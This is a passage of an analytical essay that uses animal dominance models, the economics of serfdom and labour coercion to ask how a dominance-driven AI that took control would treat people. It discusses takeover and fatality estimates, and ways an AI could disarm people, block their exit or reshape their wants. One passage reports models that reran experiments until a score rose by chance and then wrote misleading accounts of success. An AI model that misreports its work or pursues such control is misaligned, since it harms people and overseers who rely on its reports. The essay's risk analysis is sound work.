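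The dialogue offers little evidence, mainly one man's introspection and the example of one ruler who, as Byrnes says, never had absolute power. Despots had human social instincts too, and many still treated their subjects brutally, which gives the pessimist some support. This suggests that copying ordinary human instincts into an AI would not be enough. It doesn't show that no one can be trusted with absolute power, because people who fight their way to a throne are not typical.

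### Giving up control by choice

An AI could gain power without force if people gave it authority. A public dispute about this possibility began in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Elon Musk has said that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors".

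Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", so the two leaders' stated positions are closer than the dispute suggests.

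The case for delegating decisions to an AI assumes that the AI is trustworthy, so it isn't a case for obeying one that wants to dominate. If the AI is trustworthy, people may benefit greatly. The skew models are relevant if it turns out to be untrustworthy after people have given up their alternatives.

Amodei's distinction is useful but may be hard to maintain. A single self-driving car doesn't govern anyone, but if AI systems ran the farms, power stations, banks and armies, people might have little left to live on or fight with if the systems turned against them, even though each system would still be completing a task. Castro also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could then have the legal right to overrule an AI but be unable to tell when they should.

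## Would being useful to a dominance-driven AI protect people?

If people can neither leave an AI nor resist it, the AI could keep them alive because it needs them without treating them well. A farmer feeds a good plough horse but also locks the stable. In the concession model, a dominant has more reason to keep a more useful subordinate, but the subordinate still gets only what it could have had by leaving.

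### Scarce workers and serfdom

Human rulers have often depended on workers who were hard to replace. The economist Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that this dependence could make workers less free. He hypothesized that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land and needs 40 to live. A landowner gains nothing by hiring the family, because he has to offer about 100 sacks or it will farm for itself. Even if the government gives landowners all the land, they will compete for scarce workers and bid the wage up. But if the government also forbids peasants to move, the landowner can leave the family 40 sacks and take 60. The more the family can produce, the more he gains by keeping it from leaving.

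Domar based the idea on Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little without people to work it. Peasants were leaving for newly conquered land in the east and southeast. The largest landowners attracted other peasants by offering privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. Lesser landowners kept losing workers to them and wanted the state to stop peasants from moving, which it gradually did.

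Domar also argued that, without technological progress, serfdom ends when population growth makes land scarce and pushes a free worker's wage down towards bare subsistence. Owning people then brings no advantage over hiring them, and "they become free provided they stay poor". An AI might likewise let people go once their work was worth almost nothing to it, but freedom to leave would help them only if they still had land and energy to live on.

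### Two outcomes after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in the 1340s made workers scarce across much of the continent, but serfdom changed differently from region to region. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, report that serfs made up about half of the English population in 1300 and about 35% by 1400, and that only a few thousand remained by 1500. In eastern Europe, landlords imposed serfdom for the first time or strengthened it after 1500.

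English landlords tried to keep wages down with help from a law called the Statute of Labourers. As a group, they gained if everyone obeyed it, but each did better by paying more than by leaving fields empty. Workers found that higher wages elsewhere were worth the risk of a small fine. On the manors with the best records, serfdom declined mainly because people moved away, and less because they rebelled or lords freed them.

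Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain England after the plague. It also doesn't fit England before the plague well, since serfdom was common there in 1300, when workers were plentiful and cheap. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns for serfs to escape to, and growing grain exports to the west made their labour more valuable. Jedwab and colleagues also cite an argument that rulers were more likely to impose serfdom where they relied on nobles to fight for them. With so many differences, and more than a century between the plague and serfdom's advance in the east, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one.

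### Why a more productive worker can be worse off

The model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) can produce both outcomes. An employer first decides how much to spend on coercion, *g*, such as guns, guards or friendly judges. He then offers a worker a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets the outside option, *x*, minus the harm the employer can do, *g*. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, which determines the chance of success, *a*.

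Each extra unit of coercion makes refusing worse by one unit, so the employer can cut the wage for success by the same amount. He saves this money only when the work succeeds. An employer who wants an 80% chance of success saves 0.8 on average for each unit of coercion, while one who settles for 50% saves 0.5, so an employer who wants more effort has more reason to coerce.

The worker ends up no better off than if they had refused, with a net benefit of *x* − *g*. The following values assume that coercion costs the employer *g*²/2 and that effort costs the worker 4(−ln(1 − *a*) − *a*):

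| Value of a success to the employer | Outside option *x* | Chance of success *a* | Coercion *g* | Worker's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 22.6 | 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 7.3 | 1.5 | 48% | 0.48 | 1.02 |

When the work becomes three times as valuable, the worker's net benefit falls by more than half. Being useful therefore harms the worker here, whereas in the concession model an unrelated subordinate simply gains nothing from it. But raising the value of the worker's outside option by 0.5 increases the net benefit by 0.52, because the employer also demands slightly less effort and coerces slightly less.

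When workers are scarce, the goods they produce sell for more, which encourages coercion. But employers who don't use coercion also pay more, so running away becomes more attractive. Coercion rises if the value of a worker's output grows by more than the worker's outside option, and falls if it grows by less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the effect on outside options was stronger in western Europe, and the effect on output value was stronger in the east.

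Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for an AI. The model assumes that employers don't compete for workers, which was often true of serfs and slaves, and that an employer can't dictate how hard someone works. If he could, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the value of the work or on the worker's outside option. An AI that could watch every movement might come close to dictating effort, and people would then lose the small extra benefit of a better outside option.

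The type of work may matter too. Slavery has been common in work that requires effort and rarer in work that requires care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this is because workers who expect coercion prefer to learn skills they can use elsewhere rather than skills only their employer can use, since becoming more productive for that employer would bring more coercion. If an AI needed judgment or inventiveness that people could quietly hold back, it would have a reason to treat them better, as the dominant does in Bowles and Hammerstein's model when it can't force a subordinate to help.

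### Testing the effect of scarcity

Estonia provides better evidence than a comparison of England with eastern Europe. *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) uses thousands of records of how many days serfs had to work for their lords to compare manors before and after three plagues. The worst plague, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57% of the population. Some manors lost nobody while others lost everyone, and within a county, population density, soil and distance from roads did not predict a manor's losses.

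Landlords whose manors lost more people demanded more work for the same amount of land. After the last plague, a loss one standard deviation larger went with about 8% more days of forced labour, compared with 2–3% after the two earlier plagues. Leaving was difficult because the German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. Raster finds that a shortage of workers increased coercion more where serfs had fewer outside options and landlords competed less for labour.

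Klein and Ogilvie reach a similar conclusion in *Was Domar Right?*, finding that more land per worker meant more coercion on balance across 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Both studies cover societies where serfdom already existed, so they show what lords do with scarce workers they already control, but can't show that scarcity creates serfdom among free people. The case of workers already under control is more relevant to people under a dominant AI.

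### Would trade keep people useful?

All this assumes that the AI has some use for people's work. According to one economic argument, it always would, even if it were better than people at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, introduce this argument by comparing people facing an AI to ants facing people. The ants are small and weak, but our time is limited, so we might still gain by trading with them.

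Suppose an AI's machine can make 100 components or clean 10 solar panels in a day, while a person can make two components or clean one panel. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 components for every panel it cleans, while a person gives up only two. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning panels. If the AI gives the person six components for each panel cleaned, each of them gains four components per panel.

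The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Suppose the AI owns the land and energy that keep a person alive for a day, and could use them to make 12 components. If the person's work is worth only 10, the AI does better without the person. This becomes more likely as machines need fewer resources. If a small cleaning robot uses two components' worth of resources a day, nobody can get more than two components for the same work.

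The argument also assumes that the AI can't simply take what people have. If the person in the example owns the resources worth 12, the AI can gain at most 8 by trading, since the person won't clean a panel for less than two components. Seizing the resources gains it 12, minus whatever it loses in the process. Trade is better for the AI only if it would lose more than 4 by seizing them, so people still need some ability to resist, or someone to protect their property.

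### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their value. US farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 250,000 in 1920 to more than 4 million.

Horses could still pull as well as before, and farmers could have used them for jobs where the tractor's advantage was smaller. But horses eat every day, whether or not they work, and when their numbers peaked, feeding them took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Farmers could grow food to sell on that land instead. Most stopped breeding replacements, and many sold old animals for slaughter.

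Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, own land and shares, vote, and organise, all of which should help them. Economists who expect people to cope with automation usually point to new jobs and ownership. However, ownership is the most relevant part of the comparison, because an AI that had taken control of people's property would leave them in the position of a horse, which cannot own its pasture.

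The United States still has several million horses, kept mostly for sport and companionship. A dominance-driven AI might similarly keep people after their work had lost its value, because it wanted subordinates. Domar notes that Russian landowners in the early 19th century still measured their standing more by the number of male peasants they owned than by their land. But valuing people's submission would not give the AI a reason to treat them kindly. It might also be satisfied with a small number of people, or prefer to dominate other AIs.

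### Wages when computers can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people.

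A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If the computers needed to do an hour of someone's work could instead produce something worth $5, no employer has a reason to pay more than $5 for that hour. Wages could still be high if computing power remained scarce, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero. For example, if total wages stay at 50 while the output of computers grows from 50 to 4,950, labour's share falls from 50% to 1%.

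Fortune (2026) presents the theory as a reason to think most human work won't be automated, because replacing people wouldn't be worth the computing power. That might be good news in an economy with secure property rights. But people would have very little leverage, because growth would hardly slow if they all stopped working.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous argument possible. His result describes what people could earn in a market, but an AI that could force them to work would not have to pay them even that much.

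### Institutions that need people

People's usefulness also protects them indirectly, through governments and companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to people, even if no AI ever seeks power. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws in ways that make it harder for people to protect their incomes.

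Andreski argued that mass armies gave commoners bargaining power. Rulers who could send machines to fight instead would no longer need commoners' support, and could use the same machines to put down a revolt. If a dominance-driven AI appeared after such a change, people might already have lost much of their ability to resist it.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to life in countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that taxes its citizens' incomes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If it gets most of its money from oil, it can neglect them and lose little. AI could likewise give governments and companies income that doesn't depend on people. Drago and Laine recommend strengthening democratic institutions and spreading AI's capabilities widely so that ordinary people stay economically valuable.

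Researchers disagree about whether oil leads to dictatorship. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported that they had tracked countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them.

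Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, which is hard to explain if governments look after only those they need. Pensioners can vote, own property and have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. These cases suggest that people can stay well off without being useful if they keep their legal and political power. But AI might replace the judges, police and soldiers who uphold that power, which oil can't do.

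### Could rights to trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs some legal rights for people's own protection. They compare the relationship between people and a powerful AI with different goals to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. People may want to switch the AI off or retrain it, and the AI may want to prevent that. The following numbers illustrate the problem, with the AI's payoff first:

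| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **AI attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI would both prefer peace to mutual attack, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and either would lose future gains by attacking. If trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 7, peace is worth more than a successful attack, which pays 5. An AI that expects people to leave it alone then does better by leaving them alone too. If it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking first, so peace still depends on trust.

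The proposal is most convincing when the two sides are roughly matched and each has something the other wants. If people's work becomes less valuable and trade adds only 1 to the AI's payoff, peace is worth only 4 to it, and attacking is again the better option. Property rights could also speed up this change by letting the AI accumulate resources. An AI that wants to dominate also gets something from victory that trade can't offer. If ruling people is worth an extra 3 to it, an attack is worth 8, and even the original gains from trade are too small to prevent it.

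Such rights would therefore do more to restrain an AI that wants resources than one that wants rank. They might still help while courts and police can enforce the contracts against an AI, because the AI could get some of what it wants without taking over.

### How much does AI still need people?

For now, AI depends on people for a great deal, including some of the work of improving it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

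Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored higher by chance, then wrote misleading accounts of their success, so people would have had to check everything they reported.

Even newer models did not fully match the paper, though they had probably seen it in training. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But these results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming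 harder to measure.

AI also needs people for physical work, such as building power stations and repairing machines. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. Humanoid robots used it to sort metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

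At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts makes about 40 mistakes, which someone has to correct. Google did not say how many attempts the figure covers or how long the test lasted. Sorting parts is also much easier than maintaining a power grid through a storm. An AI that got rid of people today would soon lose its electricity and its supply of new chips.

An AI that took control soon would probably keep some people alive, but it would need far fewer than eight billion. The engineers who run power plants and the people who feed those engineers would be useful to it, but it might have no use for most other people. It would also have a reason to replace its remaining workers as quickly as it could, because they could threaten to stop working.

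### Would several AIs compete for people?

In the bidding game, a useful helper gets more when several dominants want it and can't easily find another. Several AIs that needed people might likewise offer them better terms. Russian magnates lured peasants away with privileges, and after the Black Death, the Italian city of Orvieto gave newcomers citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service.

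But the dominants have to want more helpers than they can get. If three AIs each need a million workers and a billion people want the jobs, none of them has to raise its offer. People's work could be essential as a whole while each person remained easy to replace.

People also have to be able to choose whom they work for. Dominants can compete for workers by buying or capturing them, which gives the workers no say. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, slave trading makes slaves worse off because the most productive employers pay the highest price and also coerce the most. AIs that traded people could make them worse off in the same way, however fiercely the AIs competed.

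Finally, the AIs might agree not to compete. Suppose a worker produces 10 and every AI has agreed to pay only 3. An AI that secretly offers 4 attracts workers from the others and gains 6 from each new worker, so it has a strong temptation to cheat. English landlords gave in to this temptation over several decades. AIs might find it easier to keep such an agreement if they could inspect one another's records or programming. They could also make it impossible for workers to accept a better offer, as the lesser Russian landowners did.

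## How far can models of animal groups be carried over to people and AI?

Biologists derived the skew formulas for wasps, birds and mongooses, and they may not hold for people and an AI. At least five differences undermine the comparison, and some of them favour people.

### A share of what?

Skew models describe how offspring are divided among the members of a group. A subordinate meerkat whose pups all die has a share of zero, but she still eats and may live for years. An AI would be dividing land, energy and food, so a share of zero would be much worse for people, who would die without these resources.

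Status and freedom don't divide like offspring either. When a group produces more offspring, both sides can have more, but two parties can't both rank first. People can also have a large share and still lack freedom. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. An AI that treated people well but could stop at any time would still dominate them, much as a kind owner dominates a pet. To be free, people would have to be able to challenge and ultimately overturn its decisions.

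The models count only each member's share of output, but people clearly value other things too, so the outlook for people is worse than the models imply. Someone who cares more about how an AI behaves than about how it could behave will find this less troubling.

### Selection, design and training

In the concession model, dominants give the minimum because more generous ones leave fewer descendants. A single AI that people have designed and trained isn't necessarily subject to this selection, so it could be much more generous than the formula predicts, or harsher than its own interests require.

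Natural selection could still shape AI, because it needs only variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competing AI systems will meet these conditions and that selection will therefore favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the conditions are minimal and that AI meets them in an unusual way. Engineers make large changes with some idea of what will happen, and they copy ideas from rival systems. This is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, and breeders can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

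In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They argue that AI capable of real Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such AI is further off than they suggest.

Breeding works only if the breeder can recognise the right animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who reward the AI lineages that benefit them. In this model, selection favours no helpful behaviour if people direct the rewards too inaccurately. Training has a similar weakness. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that AIs with different motives can behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. An AI that defers to people might value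 deference, or it might defer only to earn a good score.

This difference improves the outlook as long as people control which AIs spread and can judge them accurately. Without that, its effect is unknown.

### Concern in place of relatedness

People and an AI share no genes, so relatedness has no counterpart unless designers build concern for people into the AI. The effect of that concern would depend on how strong it is and on how much the AI still gains from extra resources when it already has a lot.

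As an illustration, suppose that an AI divides one unit of resources. It gives people a share *q*, keeps the rest, and gives people's interests a weight *a* relative to its own. If benefits rise in proportion to resources, the AI maximises

(1 − *q*) + *aq*

Each unit it gives away loses it 1 and gains it only *a*. If *a* is below 1, it gives nothing. Now suppose that benefits are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. The AI then maximises

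ln(1 − *q*) + *a* ln *q*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*/*q* = 1/(1 − *q*), so

*q* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

| Weight on people's interests *a* | People's share, proportional benefits | People's share, logarithmic benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| One billionth | 0 | One billionth |

The same level of concern for people leaves them with nothing in the first column and something in the second. The skew models belong in the first column because they count every offspring equally, which is why even a sister in full control concedes no more than she has to. The result in the second column is partly an artefact of the logarithm, which makes having nothing infinitely bad, so any concern at all guarantees people something.

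The AI safety group Redwood Research guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. It estimates a 70% chance or so that an AI would have some small motive to keep people alive and that this motive would be enough. But such a slight motive would not stop an AI from killing people to take over, or save them if several AIs were racing to expand. Overall, Redwood expects an AI takeover to kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction.

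Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI won't give something up just because it would lose little by doing so. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he won't send that to a stranger who asks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a
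 small loss is reason enough for an AI to spare us, but it doesn't show that an AI would lack the small amount of concern that Redwood has in mind.

A more basic objection is that *a* might multiply the wrong thing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with partly humanlike values would not simply have human values at a low weight. It might have something like an urge to conserve, which could lead it to preserve a version of humanity that people would not choose. Even real sympathy could go wrong. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. An AI's sympathy might also extend to teddy bears, or exclude people.

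Well-aimed concern would make the outlook much better than the models predict for strangers. Whether designers can produce it is unknown.

### Who can change the conditions?

Animals mostly accept their outside options, usefulness and strength as given, although some dominants weaken their subordinates. An AI could deliberately change all three.

In the concession model, an AI that reduced people's outside option, *x*, from 0.01 to zero would take everything they would have had and gain that 0.01 itself. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 1% of what it could produce alone on stopping people from leaving.

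The AI could also weaken several protections at once. In one version of the theory that Nonacs and Hager describe, the outside option depends on a fight over a resource such as a territory:

*x* = *cS* + (1 − *c*)*L*

Here *c* is the subordinate's chance of winning, *S* is what the resource is worth to it, and *L* is what it has if it loses. Suppose people have a 10% chance of keeping land worth 0.1 and would have nothing if they lost it. Then *x* is 0.01. If the AI disarms them and their chance falls to 1%, *x* falls to 0.001, although the land is worth as much as before.

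An AI could also change what people want. Subordinates related to the dominant accept a smaller share because they value its young. If people came to value an AI's output 2% as much as their own, then with *k* at 1.5 and *x* at 0.01, the smallest share they would accept would fall from 0.7% to zero. An AI that persuaded people to take pride in its achievements could therefore give them less.

People can also change the conditions, if they act before an AI becomes dominant. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at first decide which AI systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow. Once an AI is dominant, its ability to change the conditions hurts people.

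### An AI that wants subordinates

The dominants in the skew models benefit from subordinates only through offspring. A dominance-driven AI would also get something from having people to rank above. If that is worth *D* to it, it should keep people whenever

*k* + *D* ≥ 1 + *x*

Suppose that people add nothing to the AI's output, so *k* is 1, and that *x* is 0.01. An ordinary dominant would do better without them, but this AI would keep them if *D* were more than 0.01. They would still get only 0.01, and the AI would have a reason to stop them from leaving even though their work was worthless to it.

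Much depends on what a dominance-driven AI wants. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that people want admiration for its own sake. He would rather hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help him more. If an AI wanted freely given admiration, people would have something to withhold. But an AI content with forced admiration could go further than brainwashing. Byrnes imagines one altering people's brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human can now. Redwood counts rewiring everyone's brain in this way as a form of death.

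A desire for subordinates makes it more likely that an AI would keep somebody alive, and less likely that it would leave them free.

### From many groups to one case

Skew theory predicts differences between populations better than it predicts what happens inside a group, and humanity facing one AI would be a single group. A weak correlation across groups is little help in predicting what any one group will do. If the correlation between how hard a group is to leave and how despotic it is were 0.3, and both were normally distributed, a group that is harder than average to leave would have about a 60% chance of being more despotic than average, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be only 67%.

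The theory's record with animals may also be a poor guide to how well it would predict an AI's behaviour. Most animals don't seem to keep track of one another's outside options. An AI could measure people's alternatives closely and offer them the bare minimum, so the concession model might describe it better than it describes wasps. But the theory's success in predicting differences between populations probably comes from selection over many generations, which a single AI would not have undergone. An AI that calculates is more like the employer in an economic model than like an animal, so evidence from labour markets and serfdom deserves more weight here than evidence from animals.

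The imbalance of power could also be far greater than in any group that biologists have studied. At that extreme, the concession and tug-of-war models both predict that the subordinate gets almost nothing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both assume that the dominant acts in its own interests.

Even a correct prediction could mislead, because results can fit a model for reasons unrelated to it. Nonacs and Hager repeat a warning about this "pseudo-proof". If an AI took control and left people almost nothing, that outcome would fit the concession model even if the AI had never considered whether people could leave.

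### People and domestic animals

A rival comparison treats people as the AI's livestock or pets. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Domestic animals are useful and numerous. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of total mammal mass. Cattle and pigs have done extremely well by the standard of the skew models, which count offspring.

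They don't set the terms on which they live, though. Farmers often argue that a profitable animal must be a contented one. Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, test this with an invented but plausible barn of fixed size, where hens that are better off nearly always lay more eggs. The correlation between a hen's welfare and her output is 0.99. Their equations give these results:

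| What the farmer maximises | Hens in the barn | Space per hen (square inches) | Eggs per hen per year | Welfare per hen, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hen's welfare | 298,000 | 168 | 345 | 100% |
| Eggs per hen | 333,000 | 150 | 350 | 99% |
| Profit | 1.97 million | 25 | 108 | 28% |

A farmer who wanted the most eggs per hen would treat each one almost as well as possible. But the farmer earns money from the whole barn, and six times as many hens, though miserable, lay nearly twice as many eggs in total. Farmers keep so many hens, and crowd them so tightly, because the hens are useful. An AI that owned the land and still gained from each extra worker could treat people the same way.

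Comparisons with other animals suggest better outcomes for people. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, from the Mercatus Center, predicts that AI will domesticate people rather than destroy them, as people turned wolves into loyal companions. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points to bees, which people protect because they pollinate crops, and to wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents.

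Anyone can reach a preferred conclusion by choosing the right species, so comparing these cases is more informative than relying on any one of them. Hens can't leave, and the farmer decides how many there will be. Bees do a job that people would find hard to do themselves. The wolves and baboons are fairly evenly matched. Which case people would resemble depends on whether they could leave, whether they could resist, and whether the AI needed something they could withhold.

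### Are the models worth using at all?

Models of animal groups are easiest to justify as a list of conditions to check before giving an AI more power. The logic behind the list doesn't depend on biology, since anyone who can do better elsewhere and is free to leave has little reason to stay for less. The animal examples also provide warnings, because hens show that a useful party can still live badly and banded mongooses show that a threat may fail to deter.

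A list of precautions can also be worth following if the theory behind it is probably wrong. Suppose that keeping farms and power stations independent of AI costs 1% of output and has a 5% chance of preventing the loss of half of output. The expected saving is 2.5% of output, which is more than the cost.

The best case against the models is that they add false precision to questions people could ask without them, for example by studying the history of serfdom, which concerns human beings. Nobody can measure *k*, *x* or *b* for an AI that doesn't exist, and some version of the theory would fit almost any outcome. The list of conditions could also do harm, because people who had checked every one might then build an AI they should have left alone. If the AI were capable enough, every escape route and off switch might fail, and people's fate would depend on what it wanted, which is assumed in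 the models. Sparrow thinks that if superintelligence is a real risk, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

These objections rule out using the formulas to forecast what people would get. The objections are weaker against the list, as long as it includes what the AI wants and how anyone would find that out. The list is better at identifying danger than at establishing safety. If people could neither leave an AI nor stop it, that is a good reason not to put it in charge, but if they seem able to do both, they may have misjudged what it can do.
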